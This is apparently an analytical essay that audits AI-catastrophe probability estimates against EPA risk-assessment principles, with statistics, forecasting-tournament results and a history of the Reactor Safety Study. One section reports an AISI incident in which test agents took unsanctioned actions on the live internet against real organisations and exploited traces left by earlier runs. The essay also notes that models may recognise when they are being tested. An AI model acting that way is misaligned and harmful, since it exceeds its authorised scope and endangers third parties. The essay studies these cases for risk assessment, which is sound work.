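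Over all 38 questions, the gap between the most and least accurate groups in the tournament was 0.18 standard deviations, which was not statistically significant. A comparison group of educated members of the public scored 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant. However, individual forecasters did not beat two simple rules, one that predicted no change and one that extended the current trend. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, but the median did not clearly beat the trend rule.

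Later evidence suggests an error in the other direction. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virology experts to predict the results of a randomised trial. The nonprofit Active Site ran the trial to test whether language models help novices with molecular biology tasks in a laboratory. The models helped less than most respondents had expected. The median forecaster also predicted that 12 percent of the novices with only the internet would complete three core tasks, but 7 percent did.

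Forecasters therefore underestimated how well AI would do on tests and overestimated how much it would help people with practical work. A catastrophe estimate depends on both kinds of judgment, so the superforecasters' underestimates of test scores don't by themselves justify scaling up their risk figures.

### From forecasts for 2025 to forecasts for 2100

Nobody can score a forecast of extinction, so FRI checked whether the people who did best on the 38 short-range questions estimated the risks by 2100 differently from the others. For each risk it examined, the correlation between short-range accuracy and the long-range estimate was close to zero.

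One likely reason is that the short-range questions favoured predictions of little change. Many of them concerned unlikely events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly, which is why the simple rules did so well. A forecaster who always predicts no change will score well on such questions and will also give a very low probability of extinction. The score doesn't show whether that person would recognise when a drastic change was likely.

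The known errors also concern only part of what a catastrophe estimate requires. The Good Judgment superforecasters who assessed Carlsmith's argument already gave an 80 percent probability to premise 1, that advanced systems will be feasible. Making that 100 percent would raise the product of their medians only from 0.21 to 0.26 percent. The product is low mainly because of premises 4 to 6, on damage, disempowerment and its moral significance, and scores on mathematics problems are little evidence about those. Karger and colleagues call proxies for long-run outcomes "elusive" across this field.

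There is still a case for using short-range accuracy, because it can identify poor forecasters even if it can't rank good ones. The public's score corresponds to the 3rd percentile of tournament participants, and forecasting that badly over three years gives no reason to trust their forecasts over 78 years. FRI also looked for a correlation among people it had already selected for skill or knowledge, whose differences in ability are smaller and harder to detect. With 169 participants, a correlation weaker than about 0.15 would not be statistically significant, so a weak one could exist.

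The risk analyst Roger Cooke developed an established method for using such scores. He asks experts "seed" questions with known answers and gives more weight to the experts who answer them well. Experts score highly if the true values fall inside their ranges as often as their stated probabilities imply, and if the ranges are narrow enough to be informative. EPA's task force reports that Cooke's weighted averages outperformed equal weighting, but that the method depends on seed questions closely resembling the real one. For AI catastrophe, questions about whether developers catch misbehaving systems in time would make better seeds than questions about the price of hydrogen.

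The next group of tournament questions resolves in 2030 and will show whether people who forecast well over three years also do so over eight. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will affirm by then that artificial general intelligence exists. The superforecasters gave this a 1 percent chance and the experts 9 percent. A low-probability question like this can provide much stronger evidence against a sceptic than for one. If Bostrom does affirm it, the result will favour the experts by 9 to 1. If he doesn't, it will favour the superforecasters by only about 1.09 to 1 (0.99/0.91).

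### Named or anonymous judgments

Cooke argues that each judgment should carry its author's name, because science depends on accountability. Names also let readers check each person's field, employer and earlier statements, and see whether several forecasters work together, which would make their answers less independent. Among Carlsmith's reviewers, for example, Kokotajlo estimated 65 percent and Thorstad 0.00002 percent. Anyone who doubts either figure can read that reviewer's argument and look up his other work.

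However, experts may refuse to take part or shade their answers if they expect to have to defend an unusual view or one that conflicts with their institution's position. This is a serious problem for AI. An employee of an AI company who privately puts the risk of extinction at 20 percent may be unwilling to say so under their own name, and a researcher whose colleagues are all worried may be just as reluctant to say one in a million. Both of Carlsmith's anonymous reviewers gave lower totals than he did. Two people are too few to establish a pattern, but sceptics may want anonymity too.

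The task force reports that organisers commonly compromise by publishing the experts' names and affiliations but identifying individual judgments only by letter. This would be harder for the tournament, because its individual forecasts are already public and some of its groups are small. Readers given a list of nine climate experts might work out who gave which answer. Publishing summary counts of employers and fields would be safer for large exercises. A small panel that hopes to influence policy should name the members who consent, because readers have less reason to trust a handful of judgments from people they cannot identify.

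### Grades under Principle 6

The grades apply Principle 6 with the help of the task force's five checks.

| Item | Grade | What would change the grade |
|---|---|---|
| **Explicit use of judgment** | | |
| All estimates | Met | |
| **Selection** | | |
| Carlsmith | Not applicable | |
| Bates | Needs new work | A stated test of expertise for each respondent |
| Tournament | Met | |
| AI Impacts | Met | |
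| **Identity and interests** | | |
| Carlsmith | Met | |
| Bates's respondents | Needs new work | Each respondent's field, type of employer and possible conflicts |
| Tournament: links to existential risk work | Met | |
| Tournament: employers | Recoverable | The number of participants from each type of employer |
| **Reasons** | | |
| Carlsmith and his reviewers | Met | |
| Bates's respondents | Needs new work | A written explanation with each answer |
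| Tournament | Recoverable | Written reasons, each linked to a forecast |
| **Evidence of short-range skill** | | |
| Carlsmith | Needs new work | His scored answers to short-range questions about AI |
| Bates's respondents | Needs new work | The same questions, put to each respondent |
| Tournament | Met | |
| AI Impacts | Needs new work | Scores for respondents' short-range forecasts |

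## Finding data for the inputs

The EPA allows expert judgment, but it also wants assessors to base each input distribution on all the available information (Principle 3). When they have little, they should choose the widest family of distributions consistent with what they know and test whether another shape would change the conclusions. Under Principle 4, they can use surrogate data, which come from a different population or setting, if they justify the choice and check for biases. When they collect new data, they should follow the ordinary rules of sampling and pay particular attention to the tails, the rare extreme values they usually know least about (Principle 5).

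An assessor might borrow a survey of how much soil children swallow in one city to assess a site in another. The EPA advises collecting a little local data to check that the borrowed figures are reasonable. The concern is representativeness, or how closely the sample resembles the population the assessor is drawing conclusions about. When an EPA technical panel tested a framework for choosing input distributions by applying it to three exposure factors, representativeness was one of the two main kinds of problem it met.

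Any data on AI catastrophe are surrogate data. Assessors have to use today's systems in place of future ones, tests in place of ordinary use, and small losses in place of enormous ones. Principle 4 permits this if they justify each substitution. Carlsmith had few tests in 2021 and relied mostly on argument, but an assessor in late 2026 has more data.

### Capability and demand

Premise 1 is that advanced, planning and strategically aware (APS) systems will be feasible by 2070. Hacking is one of the powerful skills in Carlsmith's definition of these systems, and researchers measure it with benchmarks such as Cybench, a set of 40 puzzles in the style of hacking competitions. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks et al., 2025) reports that GPT-4o solved 12.5 percent of them in May 2024. Claude 3.7 Sonnet later solved about 20 percent, and Claude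 Sonnet 4.5 had reached 55 percent by October 2025.

Progress this fast, more than four decades before the deadline, supports a probability above Carlsmith's 65 percent. It doesn't show how far above, because the share of puzzles a system solves doesn't compare it with the best human hackers, and an APS system must also plan and understand its situation. Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, draw on a workshop of 22 experts and conclude that benchmarks are most useful for showing that an ability exists, and are poor measures of how likely people are to use it or how much harm would follow. Participants also worried that developers might tune systems to the tests and that systems might recognise when someone is testing them. Once a system solves every task, the benchmark can't distinguish it from a stronger one, so it provides no data for the upper tail.

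The best evidence for premise 2, on incentives, is commercial. Companies now sell agents, which are AI systems that carry out multi-step tasks with little supervision. One such agent, OpenAI's Codex CLI, solved 12.5 percent of the tasks in BountyBench, a benchmark of real software flaws from programmes that pay outsiders to find them. The payments directly measure what such work is worth to those programmes. Carlsmith's remaining doubt was that collections of specialised tools might do the work instead of agents. Developers' usage records could show how customers divide their work between agents and simpler tools.

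Unfortunately, the best data concern these two premises, and even certainty about both would raise Carlsmith's total only to 9.9 percent.

### Ten runs out of 122

Premise 3 compares how hard it is to build safe APS systems with how hard it is to build dangerous but tempting ones. Nobody has measured either difficulty directly. The closest available data come from tests in which a system goes beyond what its operators wanted.

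The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests advanced AI models for the British government, disclosed such a case in August 2026. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, staff ran a cybersecurity challenge on simulated networks 122 times, with agents based on seven models. In 10 of the runs, an agent took unsanctioned action on the live internet against real people or organisations. AISI counted 19 such actions and found no evidence that they caused real-world harm.

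The rate is 10/122, or 8.2 percent. For a proportion p from n runs, the Wilson method, which suits small counts, gives the confidence interval

(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n),

where z is 1.96 for 95 percent confidence. With p = 0.082 and n = 122, the interval runs from 4.5 to 14.4 percent. This calculation assumes that every run had the same chance of producing an unsanctioned action and that the runs were independent of one another. Both assumptions are doubtful.

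The models behaved very differently. Two of the 19 actions came from a single run of GPT-5.6 Sol, and Mythos 5 took the other 17, so the counts are as follows:

| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 20.9% | 11.4% to 35.2% |
| OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 2.9% | 0.5% to 14.5% |
| Five other models combined | 44 | 0 | 0% | 0% to 8.0% |
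| All seven | 122 | 10 | 8.2% | 4.5% to 14.4% |

The overall rate therefore depends on how often AISI chose to run each model. If AISI had run every model the same number of times and each model had kept its own rate, the overall rate would have been 3.4 percent.

The runs also influenced one another. AISI describes the 19 actions as a few connected behaviours, most of them part of one sustained line of activity, and reports that later agents found and used things an earlier agent had left online. Suppose, with invented figures, that the runs fall into groups of ten and that outcomes within a group have a correlation of 0.2. The 122 runs then contain as much information as

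122 / (1 + 9 × 0.2) = 44

independent ones, and the interval widens to roughly 3 to 20 percent.

### What population the runs represent

Even a perfectly measured rate would apply only to runs like these. AISI had deliberately opened the internet connection and switched off the developers' cyber classifiers, the filters that normally block dangerous behaviour. In some runs, a mistake in the prompt made the challenge appear impossible to solve within the intended scope. Nobody had specifically told the agents not to use the open internet in this way. These conditions probably made the rate higher than it would be in ordinary use, although some agents acted this way even when they had what they needed to solve the challenge as intended. AISI notes that the models aren't commercially available in the configurations it tested, and that it can't yet say how likely such behaviour is elsewhere.

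Other differences could bias the figure in the opposite direction. The systems in premise 3 would be more capable than these and might work on longer tasks with more at stake. A system that recognises a test might also behave better than it would in real use. But an agent that mistakes the real world for a fictional exercise may act more recklessly. AISI is still unsure what the agents believed about their situation and calls its findings mixed.

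An assessor could easily turn the result into a tidy input distribution and use it for premise 3. The total would then depend on what the assessor chose to count:

| Figure used for premise 3 | Value | Carlsmith's total |
|---|---|---|
| Share of all runs | 8.2% | 1.1% |
| Share of Mythos 5 runs | 20.9% | 2.7% |
| Share of models with at least one such run | 28.6% | 3.7% |
| Carlsmith's own judgment | 40% | 5.1% |

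Premise 3 concerns how hard two kinds of system are to build. The first three figures don't estimate that, because they measure how often an existing system misbehaves. The runs don't show whether a developer could remove the behaviour with a week of further training or would find it returning in a new form each time. The 8.2 percent comes from a sample of the wrong population, although having a sample and an interval makes it look more scientific than Carlsmith's 40 percent.

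The AISI runs still count somewhat in favour of premise 3. They are much better evidence than Carlsmith had in 2021 that systems can pursue a goal persistently, by routes their operators did not intend. They also show that the developers' alignment training did not reliably prevent such actions under these conditions.

AISI could collect more informative data by randomly assigning runs to different conditions, with the classifiers on or off, the task solvable or not, and explicit limits present or absent. Under Principle 5, the EPA lists two-stage sampling, in which assessors use a first sample to decide how large the second must be. With the 122 runs as the first stage, an assessor would need about 530 independent runs in each condition to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a fall in the rate from 8.2 to 4.1 percent. AISI has already reviewed the records of the original runs, so it could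 also publish each run's outcome, along with the model and whether the prompt was faulty.

### Rare and very large losses

Premise 4 requires deployed systems to cause more than about a trillion dollars of damage, which makes it a question about the tail. The absence of known harm in 122 test runs says little about it. If no harm occurs in n independent runs, the 95 percent upper limit on the rate is

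1 − 0.05^(1/n),

which is 2.4 percent for n = 122. If people used agents for a million runs a day, that limit would allow up to 24,000 harmful runs daily. To show with the same confidence that the rate is below one in a million, a tester would need about three million runs without harm. Even then, the test would limit only how often harm occurs, while a single extreme event could account for most of the damage.

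Near misses provide some further evidence. AISI reports that in several cases the margin between failure and success was narrow and depended on an alert person rather than a reliable technical barrier. An assessor could record how many safeguards each attempt got past, which would be more informative than the number of completed disasters, since that number is still zero.

Records of incidents outside tests are growing too, but they have their own biases. Jackson and colleagues point out that public databases often lack details of which AI tools were involved or how much they contributed, and that estimates of losses vary widely between sources. AI companies can see more. For example, Guru, Moix and Klein (2026), writing for Anthropic, analysed 832 accounts in a study of how attackers use AI in cyber operations. Such a sample leaves out anyone the company failed to notice. It also concerns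 deliberate misuse, which Carlsmith excludes, so it can help estimate the size of the damage but not how often AI systems cause it for reasons of their own.

No direct data exist for premise 5, because AI systems have never come close to disempowering humanity. The AISI case is a very weak surrogate. Staff stopped all the runs within an hour of the security alert, but the unsanctioned activity had begun three days earlier. They also owned the machines and could shut them down, which might not be possible in the situation Carlsmith describes. Timed exercises, in which organisations try to regain control of systems they depend on, would be a better surrogate. Premise 6 has no data either, since it is largely a value judgement.

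### A model of AI-assisted cybercrime

Assessors of narrower AI risks have more data, so their work shows what the six-premise model could gain from it. Murray and colleagues modelled nine kinds of cyberattack, ranging from amateur fraud to espionage by states. For each one, they estimated

yearly loss = attackers × attempts per attacker × chance of success × damage per success.

Suppose that 100 groups each make 20 attempts a year, that 5 percent succeed, and that each success costs the victim $200,000. These invented figures give a yearly loss of $20 million. If AI raised each of the four factors by a fifth, the loss would more than double, because 1.2⁴ ≈ 2.07.

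Murray and colleagues drew their inputs from three sources. They first set a baseline for attackers who get no significant help from AI, using figures from government agencies, police, the media and security companies. They then used Cybench and BountyBench scores to represent AI capability. Finally, experts estimated how each factor would change if attackers had a system that could solve a given benchmark task. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) describes the general procedure.

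The team approached 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine took part. Each gave a best guess, a lowest and highest plausible value, and their confidence that the truth lay between the two. They discussed their answers in a workshop led by superforecasters and then answered again. One scenario, ransomware attacks on small companies, required about 50 sets of estimates from every expert. For the other eight scenarios, the team had a language model play five different experts, and one human expert checked the results for implausible values.

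Murray and colleagues combined the estimates in a Monte Carlo simulation that drew all the factors from one expert at a time. This keeps each person's optimistic or pessimistic answers together, which Bates's simulation of AI risk did not do. The AI of October 2025 raised expected losses above the baseline in seven of the nine scenarios and lowered them in the other two, which covered espionage and ransomware attacks against large companies. The decreases partly reflect the simulated experts' answers that AI tools might hinder skilled attackers, but those experts' ranges were also narrower than the baseline's, which lowered the averages without good reason.

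Human and simulated experts both assessed the ransomware scenario for small companies, so the human estimates can be used to check the simulated ones. The two groups' probabilities differed by 6 percent on average, but the simulated experts' estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers, were up to 70 percent lower. When the estimates were multiplied together, the increase in total losses predicted by the humans was in some cases more than ten times as large. Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact numbers for decisions.

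This model is better supported than the six-premise model in one important way. Cyberattacks happen every year, so the baseline rests partly on recorded events, and later losses can show whether a forecast was roughly right. But Murray and colleagues concede that no objective data connect a benchmark score to a change in real attacks, so the decisive step still depends on expert judgment. They also note that their experts estimated average damage and may not have allowed properly for rare, catastrophic attacks.

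### Other models of narrower risks

*Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms*, from the research organisation Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), examines one of those rarer events. It draws on past outbreaks of worms, programs that spread by themselves between computers, and on a survey of cybersecurity experts and skilled forecasters. In a scenario where AI gives many moderately skilled attackers an ability that only the best have now, the median probability of at least one worm causing $10 billion of damage in 2026 roughly tripled, and median expected losses for the year rose two- to fivefold, to tens of billions of dollars. Past outbreaks provide some evidence for a forecast at the $10 billion level, but Carlsmith's threshold for premise 4 is a hundred times higher, beyond the range of these cases.

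Proportional increases mean little without a starting level. GovAI's *Estimating Global Yearly Cybercrime Damage Costs* attempts to provide one for all cybercrime, so that governments and companies can decide how large an increase should trigger action. Nobody could construct a similar baseline for AI takeovers. *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (2025), an earlier attempt to link test scores to risk, treats loss of control as unprecedented by definition and concludes that early estimates of such risks must rely heavily on experts.

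Another approach is to ask for less precision. *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues, 2025) turns methods from the nuclear and aerospace industries into a workbook for assessing AI systems. Its users place the likelihood and severity of each harm in a band and write down the evidence and assumptions behind the choice. For premise 3, a band of 20 to 60 percent with reasons would be easier to defend than 40 percent alone. It would also satisfy Principle 3 better, since the EPA prefers wide distributions where data are scarce.

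Adding detail to a model doesn't necessarily improve it. Jackson and colleagues note that the number of possible dependencies grows much faster than the number of inputs. The six premises form 15 pairs, and splitting each premise in two would produce 66. Because the field has so little data, an assessor would have to guess most of these dependencies, which could make a larger model less reliable than a small one.

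### Why an estimate needs a date and an update rule

Data on AI go out of date quickly. Murray and colleagues use "state-of-the-art AI" to mean the systems of October 2025. GovAI surveyed its experts about worms in 2025, before the release of Claude Mythos. By July 2026, AISI was testing Mythos 5. A reader who doesn't know these dates can't tell which developments an estimate already reflects, and may count them twice or leave them out.

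Carlsmith gives dates for both his original estimate and his later revision to more than 10 percent, but he doesn't say what evidence caused the change. An update rule written in advance would let readers follow such a revision. Participants in the workshop reported by Jackson and colleagues broadly agreed that changes in the evidence, and not just a fixed calendar, should trigger updates. Their triggers included the release of a much more capable model, a new kind of attack, a new test result and the failure of a core assumption. They also wanted assessors to keep a list of the assumptions and evidence behind each input, so that they could see which assumptions a new development had undermined.

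A rule can also specify the size of the change. Suppose that an author gives premise 3 a probability of 40 percent and expects that testers will report unsanctioned actions like those at AISI within a year with a probability of 60 percent if the premise is true and 30 percent if it is false. A report would then raise premise 3 to

(0.4 × 0.6) / (0.4 × 0.6 + 0.6 × 0.3) = 57 percent,

and Carlsmith's total to 7.3 percent. A year without such a report would lower premise 3 to 28 percent and the total to 3.5 percent. The two conditional probabilities are invented, and people would disagree about them. But an author who writes them down beforehand can't treat every result as confirmation.

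The rule must also define what counts as one piece of evidence. If the author treated each of AISI's 10 runs as separate evidence of the same strength, the probability of premise 3 would rise from 40 to 99.9 percent. Updating once for the whole incident is far more reasonable because the runs were closely connected. The author should then reconsider premises 4 and 5, because harder alignment would make both more likely.

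### Grades under Principles 3 to 5

The grades apply to the data behind the six-premise model. Several items have become recoverable since 2021 because developers or testing institutes now hold relevant records. Someone would still have to justify using those records as surrogates.

| Item | Grade in 2021 | Grade in late 2026 | What would change the grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Premise 1: tests of planning and powerful skills | Needs new work | Recoverable | Full test records, with comparisons to the best humans |
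| Premise 2: demand for agents | Needs new work | Recoverable | Developers' usage records, divided between agents and simpler tools |
| Premise 3: how often systems exceed their instructions in tests | Needs new work | Recoverable | The outcome and conditions of every run |
| Premise 3: how hard the behaviour is to prevent | Needs new work | Needs new work | Repeated attempts to remove it, with their cost and success rate |
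| Premise 4: unintended actions by deployed systems | Needs new work | Needs new work | Incident reports that record what the AI did and how often people used it |
| Premise 4: the largest losses | Needs new work | Needs new work | A separate model of extreme damage |
| Premise 5: surrogate data on regaining control | Needs new work | Needs new work | Timed exercises with systems that people depend on |
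| Date of the estimate | Met | Met | |
| Update rule | Needs new work | Needs new work | Stated triggers, and the size of the change each would cause |

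## Requirements that no estimate of a single unprecedented event can meet

So far, the audit has found no requirement that these estimates fail in principle, even though the century cannot be repeated. Critics could still ask authors to sample the final outcome, separate its variability from uncertainty about it, list every route to it, score the forecast afterwards, and get independent assessors to agree. All five demands look impossible to meet. For each one, an auditor has to check whether it really is impossible and whether the EPA makes it.

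### Sampling an event that has never happened

Assessors judge whether data are representative by comparing a sample with a population. They cannot do this for the final outcome, an unprecedented AI catastrophe, because it has neither. Nobody can draw a sample from an imagined population of possible futures.

Under Principle 12, analysts should also discuss goodness-of-fit tests, which check whether their observations could have come from the distribution they assumed. Carlsmith's 5 percent estimate has neither observations of catastrophes nor a fitted curve, so there is nothing to test and the right grade is "not applicable". The missing test matters less than it might seem, because the EPA warns that these tests detect only gross errors when samples are small.

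An author can still meet Condition 2 by stating that no sample of the final outcome exists. The proviso before the Conditions, which requires adequate supporting data, is harder to meet. Assessors can collect surrogate data for the earlier premises, and even a weak surrogate for premise 5, on permanent disempowerment. But the EPA advises checking surrogates against data from the case itself, and assessors can never do this for premise 5 or the final outcome. Nobody could therefore show that those surrogates were adequate, so the estimate fails the proviso.

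### Variability when there is only one event

Principle 7 calls for separating variability from uncertainty because the separation shows where more data would help. A single event has no variability, and no observation could reveal any. In the earlier example of easy and hard alignment, the risk p is equally likely to be 0.9 or 15.1 percent, so the overall chance of catastrophe is 8.0 percent. Someone who is sure that p is exactly 8.0 percent gives the same chance. The outcome is therefore equally probable on both views, whether or not a catastrophe occurs.

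Two separate worlds with the same unknown p would be different. The chance of a catastrophe in both would be

E[p²] = E[p]² + Var(p),

where E is the mean and Var the variance. That is 1.14 percent on the first view and 0.64 percent on the second, so a large collection of such pairs would show which view was right. Repetition makes the spread visible, and human history doesn't repeat.

The EPA asks for the separation only "where possible", and Principle 7 leaves the method to be decided case by case. The fair grade for the final outcome is therefore "not applicable". Other parts of an estimate do involve populations that vary, such as deployed AI systems and the opinions of survey respondents, and Bates and the tournament's organisers could still describe that variation separately.

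In Principle 8, the EPA warns that ordinary data analysis tends to understate uncertainty because it considers only random error within a data set and ignores errors in the model. This warning applies even to a single event. In Bates's simulation, random error moved the mean by at most a few tenths of a percentage point, while choosing a different average lowered the answer from 9.7 to 1.6 percent.

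### Routes to catastrophe that nobody listed

Carlsmith calls his estimates lower bounds and would add a percentage point or two for power-seeking that doesn't fit all six premises. He can't prove that addition is enough, because he would need to know the routes to catastrophe he hasn't thought of.

The EPA treats incomplete analysis as a source of scenario uncertainty, meaning a lack of knowledge about the situation being modelled. Under Principle 10, analysts should look for the full range of uncertainties and disclose which ones the analysis covers and which it doesn't. Carlsmith does this, so he meets the requirement even though a complete list of uncertainties is impossible.

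Omitted routes make the total too low, but it is a lower bound only if the probabilities of the listed premises aren't too high. With the superforecasters' 5 percent for premise 5, Carlsmith's total falls from 5.1 to 0.6 percent, and the omitted routes would have to add 4.5 percentage points to bring it back.

The tournament asked about extinction from AI by any route. But forecasters' estimates will leave out any route they overlook, and readers can't tell from the median which routes the forecasters considered.

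### Inductive, deductive and subjective grounds

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, made the best-known case against relying on these estimates in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024). They argue that a government that restricts the open release of AI models owes a justification to the people and companies harmed by the restriction. A probability estimate can provide that justification only if it has grounds that a sceptic could accept. They examine three possible kinds of grounds and conclude that none is adequate.

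Inductive grounds for an estimate come from similar past cases, which statisticians call a reference class. A car insurer can use accidents among similar drivers. Its estimates might vary by 20 percent depending on the data it chooses, which is accurate enough for insurance. For AI catastrophe, people have used animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and accidents with mass deaths as reference classes. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that none of these indicates whether anyone will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it. They say the difference from car insurance is one of degree, because choosing a reference class always takes some judgment.

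Deductive grounds come from a model that one has reason to trust. The risk from asteroids is an example. Scientists have observed thousands of small impacts and can extrapolate to the frequency of large ones. They can also use physics and data from nuclear tests to estimate how large an impact must be to raise enough dust to ruin agriculture worldwide. The closest equivalent for AI is a model that infers the computing power needed for human-level AI from the brain's computing power, like the one by Cotra that Carlsmith cites. Its assumptions are much less well supported, and it doesn't cover loss of control.

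That leaves subjective judgment, which Narayanan and Kapoor call "feelings dressed up as numbers". In the 2022 tournament, a quarter of the AI experts put the risk of extinction by 2100 at 12 percent or more, while a quarter of the superforecasters gave figures too low to distinguish from zero on a graph. According to the essay, the participants' written reasons were much like anyone's speculation about superintelligent AI.

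### Scoring a forecast of extinction

Forecasts of extinction can add little to the track record that might persuade a sceptic to trust a forecaster. Nobody will be left to score them if extinction happens, and survival would provide little evidence about which forecaster was better. If AI has not caused extinction by 2100, that outcome will favour the superforecasters' median of 0.38 percent over the AI experts' 3 percent by a likelihood ratio of only 0.9962/0.97, or about 1.03 to 1.

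This failure is also real, but it violates none of the eight Conditions. The EPA lists verification studies and field tests among the things to consider when choosing a model, but it never requires authors to compare their final figure with what later happened.

Forecasters are usually judged on their scores on other questions instead, although short-range accuracy in the tournament was almost uncorrelated with the long-range estimates. Narayanan and Kapoor give a statistical reason to expect little from such scores. In their example, two forecasters know the true probability of every event, but one of them never gives a forecast below 1 percent. They answer different sets of questions, whose true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1. Under the logarithmic rule, which scores people on the logarithm of the probability they gave to what happened, it would take about a hundred million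 questions for the better forecaster to have a 95 percent chance of the better score. Under the Brier rule, which uses the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, it would take about a trillion.

These numbers depend heavily on the assumption that the two forecasters answer different questions. Participants in a tournament answer the same ones, so luck on the questions where they agree affects both scores equally and cancels out. Roughly 100,000 shared questions would then be enough under either rule, or about a thousand if every question concerned an event with a true probability below 1 percent. An organiser could plausibly write a thousand such questions. To expose a forecaster who never gives a probability below one in 10,000, the organiser would need about 100,000 questions on events rarer than that.

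Skill at forecasting rare events is therefore hard to measure, but not always impossible. The reference class is a harder problem. As Narayanan and Kapoor point out, a forecaster with an excellent record on elections wouldn't convince anyone that aliens were about to land.

They also suspect that scoring rules inflate forecasts, because the logarithmic rule infinitely penalizes anyone who gives zero probability to something that then happens. In a note, they explain that an unsure forecaster does best by reporting the mean of the plausible values. Someone who considers 0.1, 1 and 10 percent equally likely should report 3.7 percent, although the middle value is 1 percent. The mean is the right number for calculating expected harm, even if it may look like an exaggeration.

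### Agreement between assessors

Two people can have the same evidence, make no mistakes and still disagree, because they began with different probabilities. Suppose one starts at 1 percent and the other at 20 percent. Both then see evidence that is ten times as likely if a catastrophe is coming as if one is not. They should move to 9 and 71 percent. If the evidence were a thousand times as likely, they would largely agree, at 91 and 99.6 percent.

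People could in principle agree on the probability of a single event, but so far the evidence has been too weak to produce agreement. Persistent disagreement doesn't count against an estimate under the EPA's 1997 reproducibility test, which covers only the calculation, but it would under the agency's stricter 2026 definition.

Forecasters can also come to agree without any new evidence about AI. Narayanan and Kapoor note that the tournament's published medians could anchor later participants, whom organisers reward for predicting one another's answers.

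### Replies to the argument

Doom Debates' *P(Doom) Estimates Shouldn't Inform Policy* (2024), a podcast episode released soon after the essay, says the essay misunderstands the basics of Bayesian epistemology, which treats probabilities as degrees of belief. On this view, people can state a probability without a reference class. The EPA text supports the Bayesian side here because it accepts degrees of belief as probabilities, alongside long-run frequencies.

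Narayanan and Kapoor largely agree that people may assign probabilities to unique events, so recognising beliefs as probabilities doesn't answer their objection. They describe that objection as empirical. They think the existing estimates lack justification, though in theory this could change. They ask whether a belief has enough support to justify a costly policy, which is close to what the EPA asks with its proviso.

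A commenter on the essay objected that uncertainty applies in both directions. Narayanan and Kapoor write that restrictions on AI development are likely to increase existential risk, which is also a forecast about an unprecedented event. In partial defence, they argue that those who want to limit other people's freedom bear the burden of proof. That is a reasonable rule for deciding who has to argue first, but it doesn't make their forecast more reliable. They also favour policies that would help even if the risk were "negligible", but they give no number, so readers can't tell whether that means one in a thousand or one in a billion.

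Another commenter pointed out that AI risk has no baseline that excludes human action. An astronomer can estimate the risk from asteroids as if nobody would try to deflect one, and the result shows the value of deflection. But AI would not exist without human activity, and companies improve safety partly to sell better products. Forecasters can still answer the same question under two stated policies, as the experts in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* did, so the commenter went too far in concluding that probabilities are useless here.

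Some critics distinguish risk, which people can measure from past experience, from what economists call Knightian uncertainty, where no such statistics exist. In a comment on the Effective Altruism Forum, Jhrosenberg and a co-author concede that nuclear war is close to a textbook case of Knightian uncertainty, but argue that breaking the problem into pieces makes forecasting easier and moves it closer to measurable risk. Nuclear engineers had tested that idea on a large scale in the 1970s.

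### The Reactor Safety Study

When the US Atomic Energy Commission began a study of reactor accidents in 1972, no commercial reactor had had a core melt, in which the fuel overheats and melts. Earlier attempts to estimate the probability of one had given wildly inconsistent results, according to the American Nuclear Society's *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study*. Stephen Hanauer, a safety official at the commission, asked, "Do we dare undertake such a study till we really know how?"

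Norman Rasmussen led the Reactor Safety Study, which the new Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) published in October 1975. His team drew event trees, which trace a fault forward to its possible consequences, and fault trees, which trace a failure back to its possible causes. They gave each component a probability of failure and combined thousands of these probabilities into one figure for a core melt, which they judged accurate within a factor of five.

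After complaints from Congress, the NRC appointed a review panel under the physicist Harold Lewis. Lewis, Budnitz and colleagues (1978) praised the method as sound in their *Risk Assessment Review Group Report to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission*. They could not tell whether the probability of a core melt was too high or too low, but they were certain that the error bounds of a factor of five were too narrow. The original team had too little data, had handled some of its statistics badly, and had not properly allowed for a single cause disabling several components at once.

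The panel's most striking example concerns three adjacent control rods, which have to slide into the core to shut the reactor down. One rod fails about once in 10,000 attempts. If the three fail independently, the chance that all of them fail is (10⁻⁴)³ = 10⁻¹². If one failure in a hundred takes the others with it, the chance is 10⁻² × 10⁻⁴ = 10⁻⁶. The study took the geometric mean of these two bounds:

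√(10⁻¹² × 10⁻⁶) = 10⁻⁹.

The arithmetic mean would have been 5 × 10⁻⁷, or 500 times as high. Lewis and colleagues wrote that the arbitrariness of the procedure "boggles the mind". Bates's result differed by a factor of six depending on which of the same two averages he used.

The panel considered subjective probabilities necessary. It cited horse racing, where the final odds reflect the opinions of experienced people and match the results remarkably well over the long run. But it pointed out that Rasmussen's team had used such judgments only for individual steps, and that nobody had supplied one for the core melt as a whole. It also advised extra caution where people had no experience at all, as with the rupture of a reactor's pressure vessel. By these standards, Carlsmith's step-by-step estimate is better than a direct forecast of catastrophe, but his last premises all call for that extra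 caution because they concern events nobody has experienced.

Lewis and colleagues also called completeness conceptually impossible for event trees and fault trees. They asked instead for reasonable assurance that the omitted accidents contributed little. The study had treated fires, earthquakes and accidents started by people as negligible, but the panel was not convinced.

In January 1979 the commission announced that it no longer considered the study's overall risk figure reliable, though it supported wider use of the method (NRC, 1979). Staff could use the method to compare the importance of different accidents or designs, but not to estimate absolute probabilities of failure without an adequate database.

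### What operating experience later allowed

By 1978 the largest commercial reactors had run for about 300 reactor-years without a core melt. If every reactor had the same yearly risk of a melt, the 95 percent upper limit on that risk was 1.0 percent. Lowering that limit to one in 20,000 would have taken about 60,000 reactor-years without a melt. Operating experience could therefore show that an estimate was far too low long before it could confirm a very small one.

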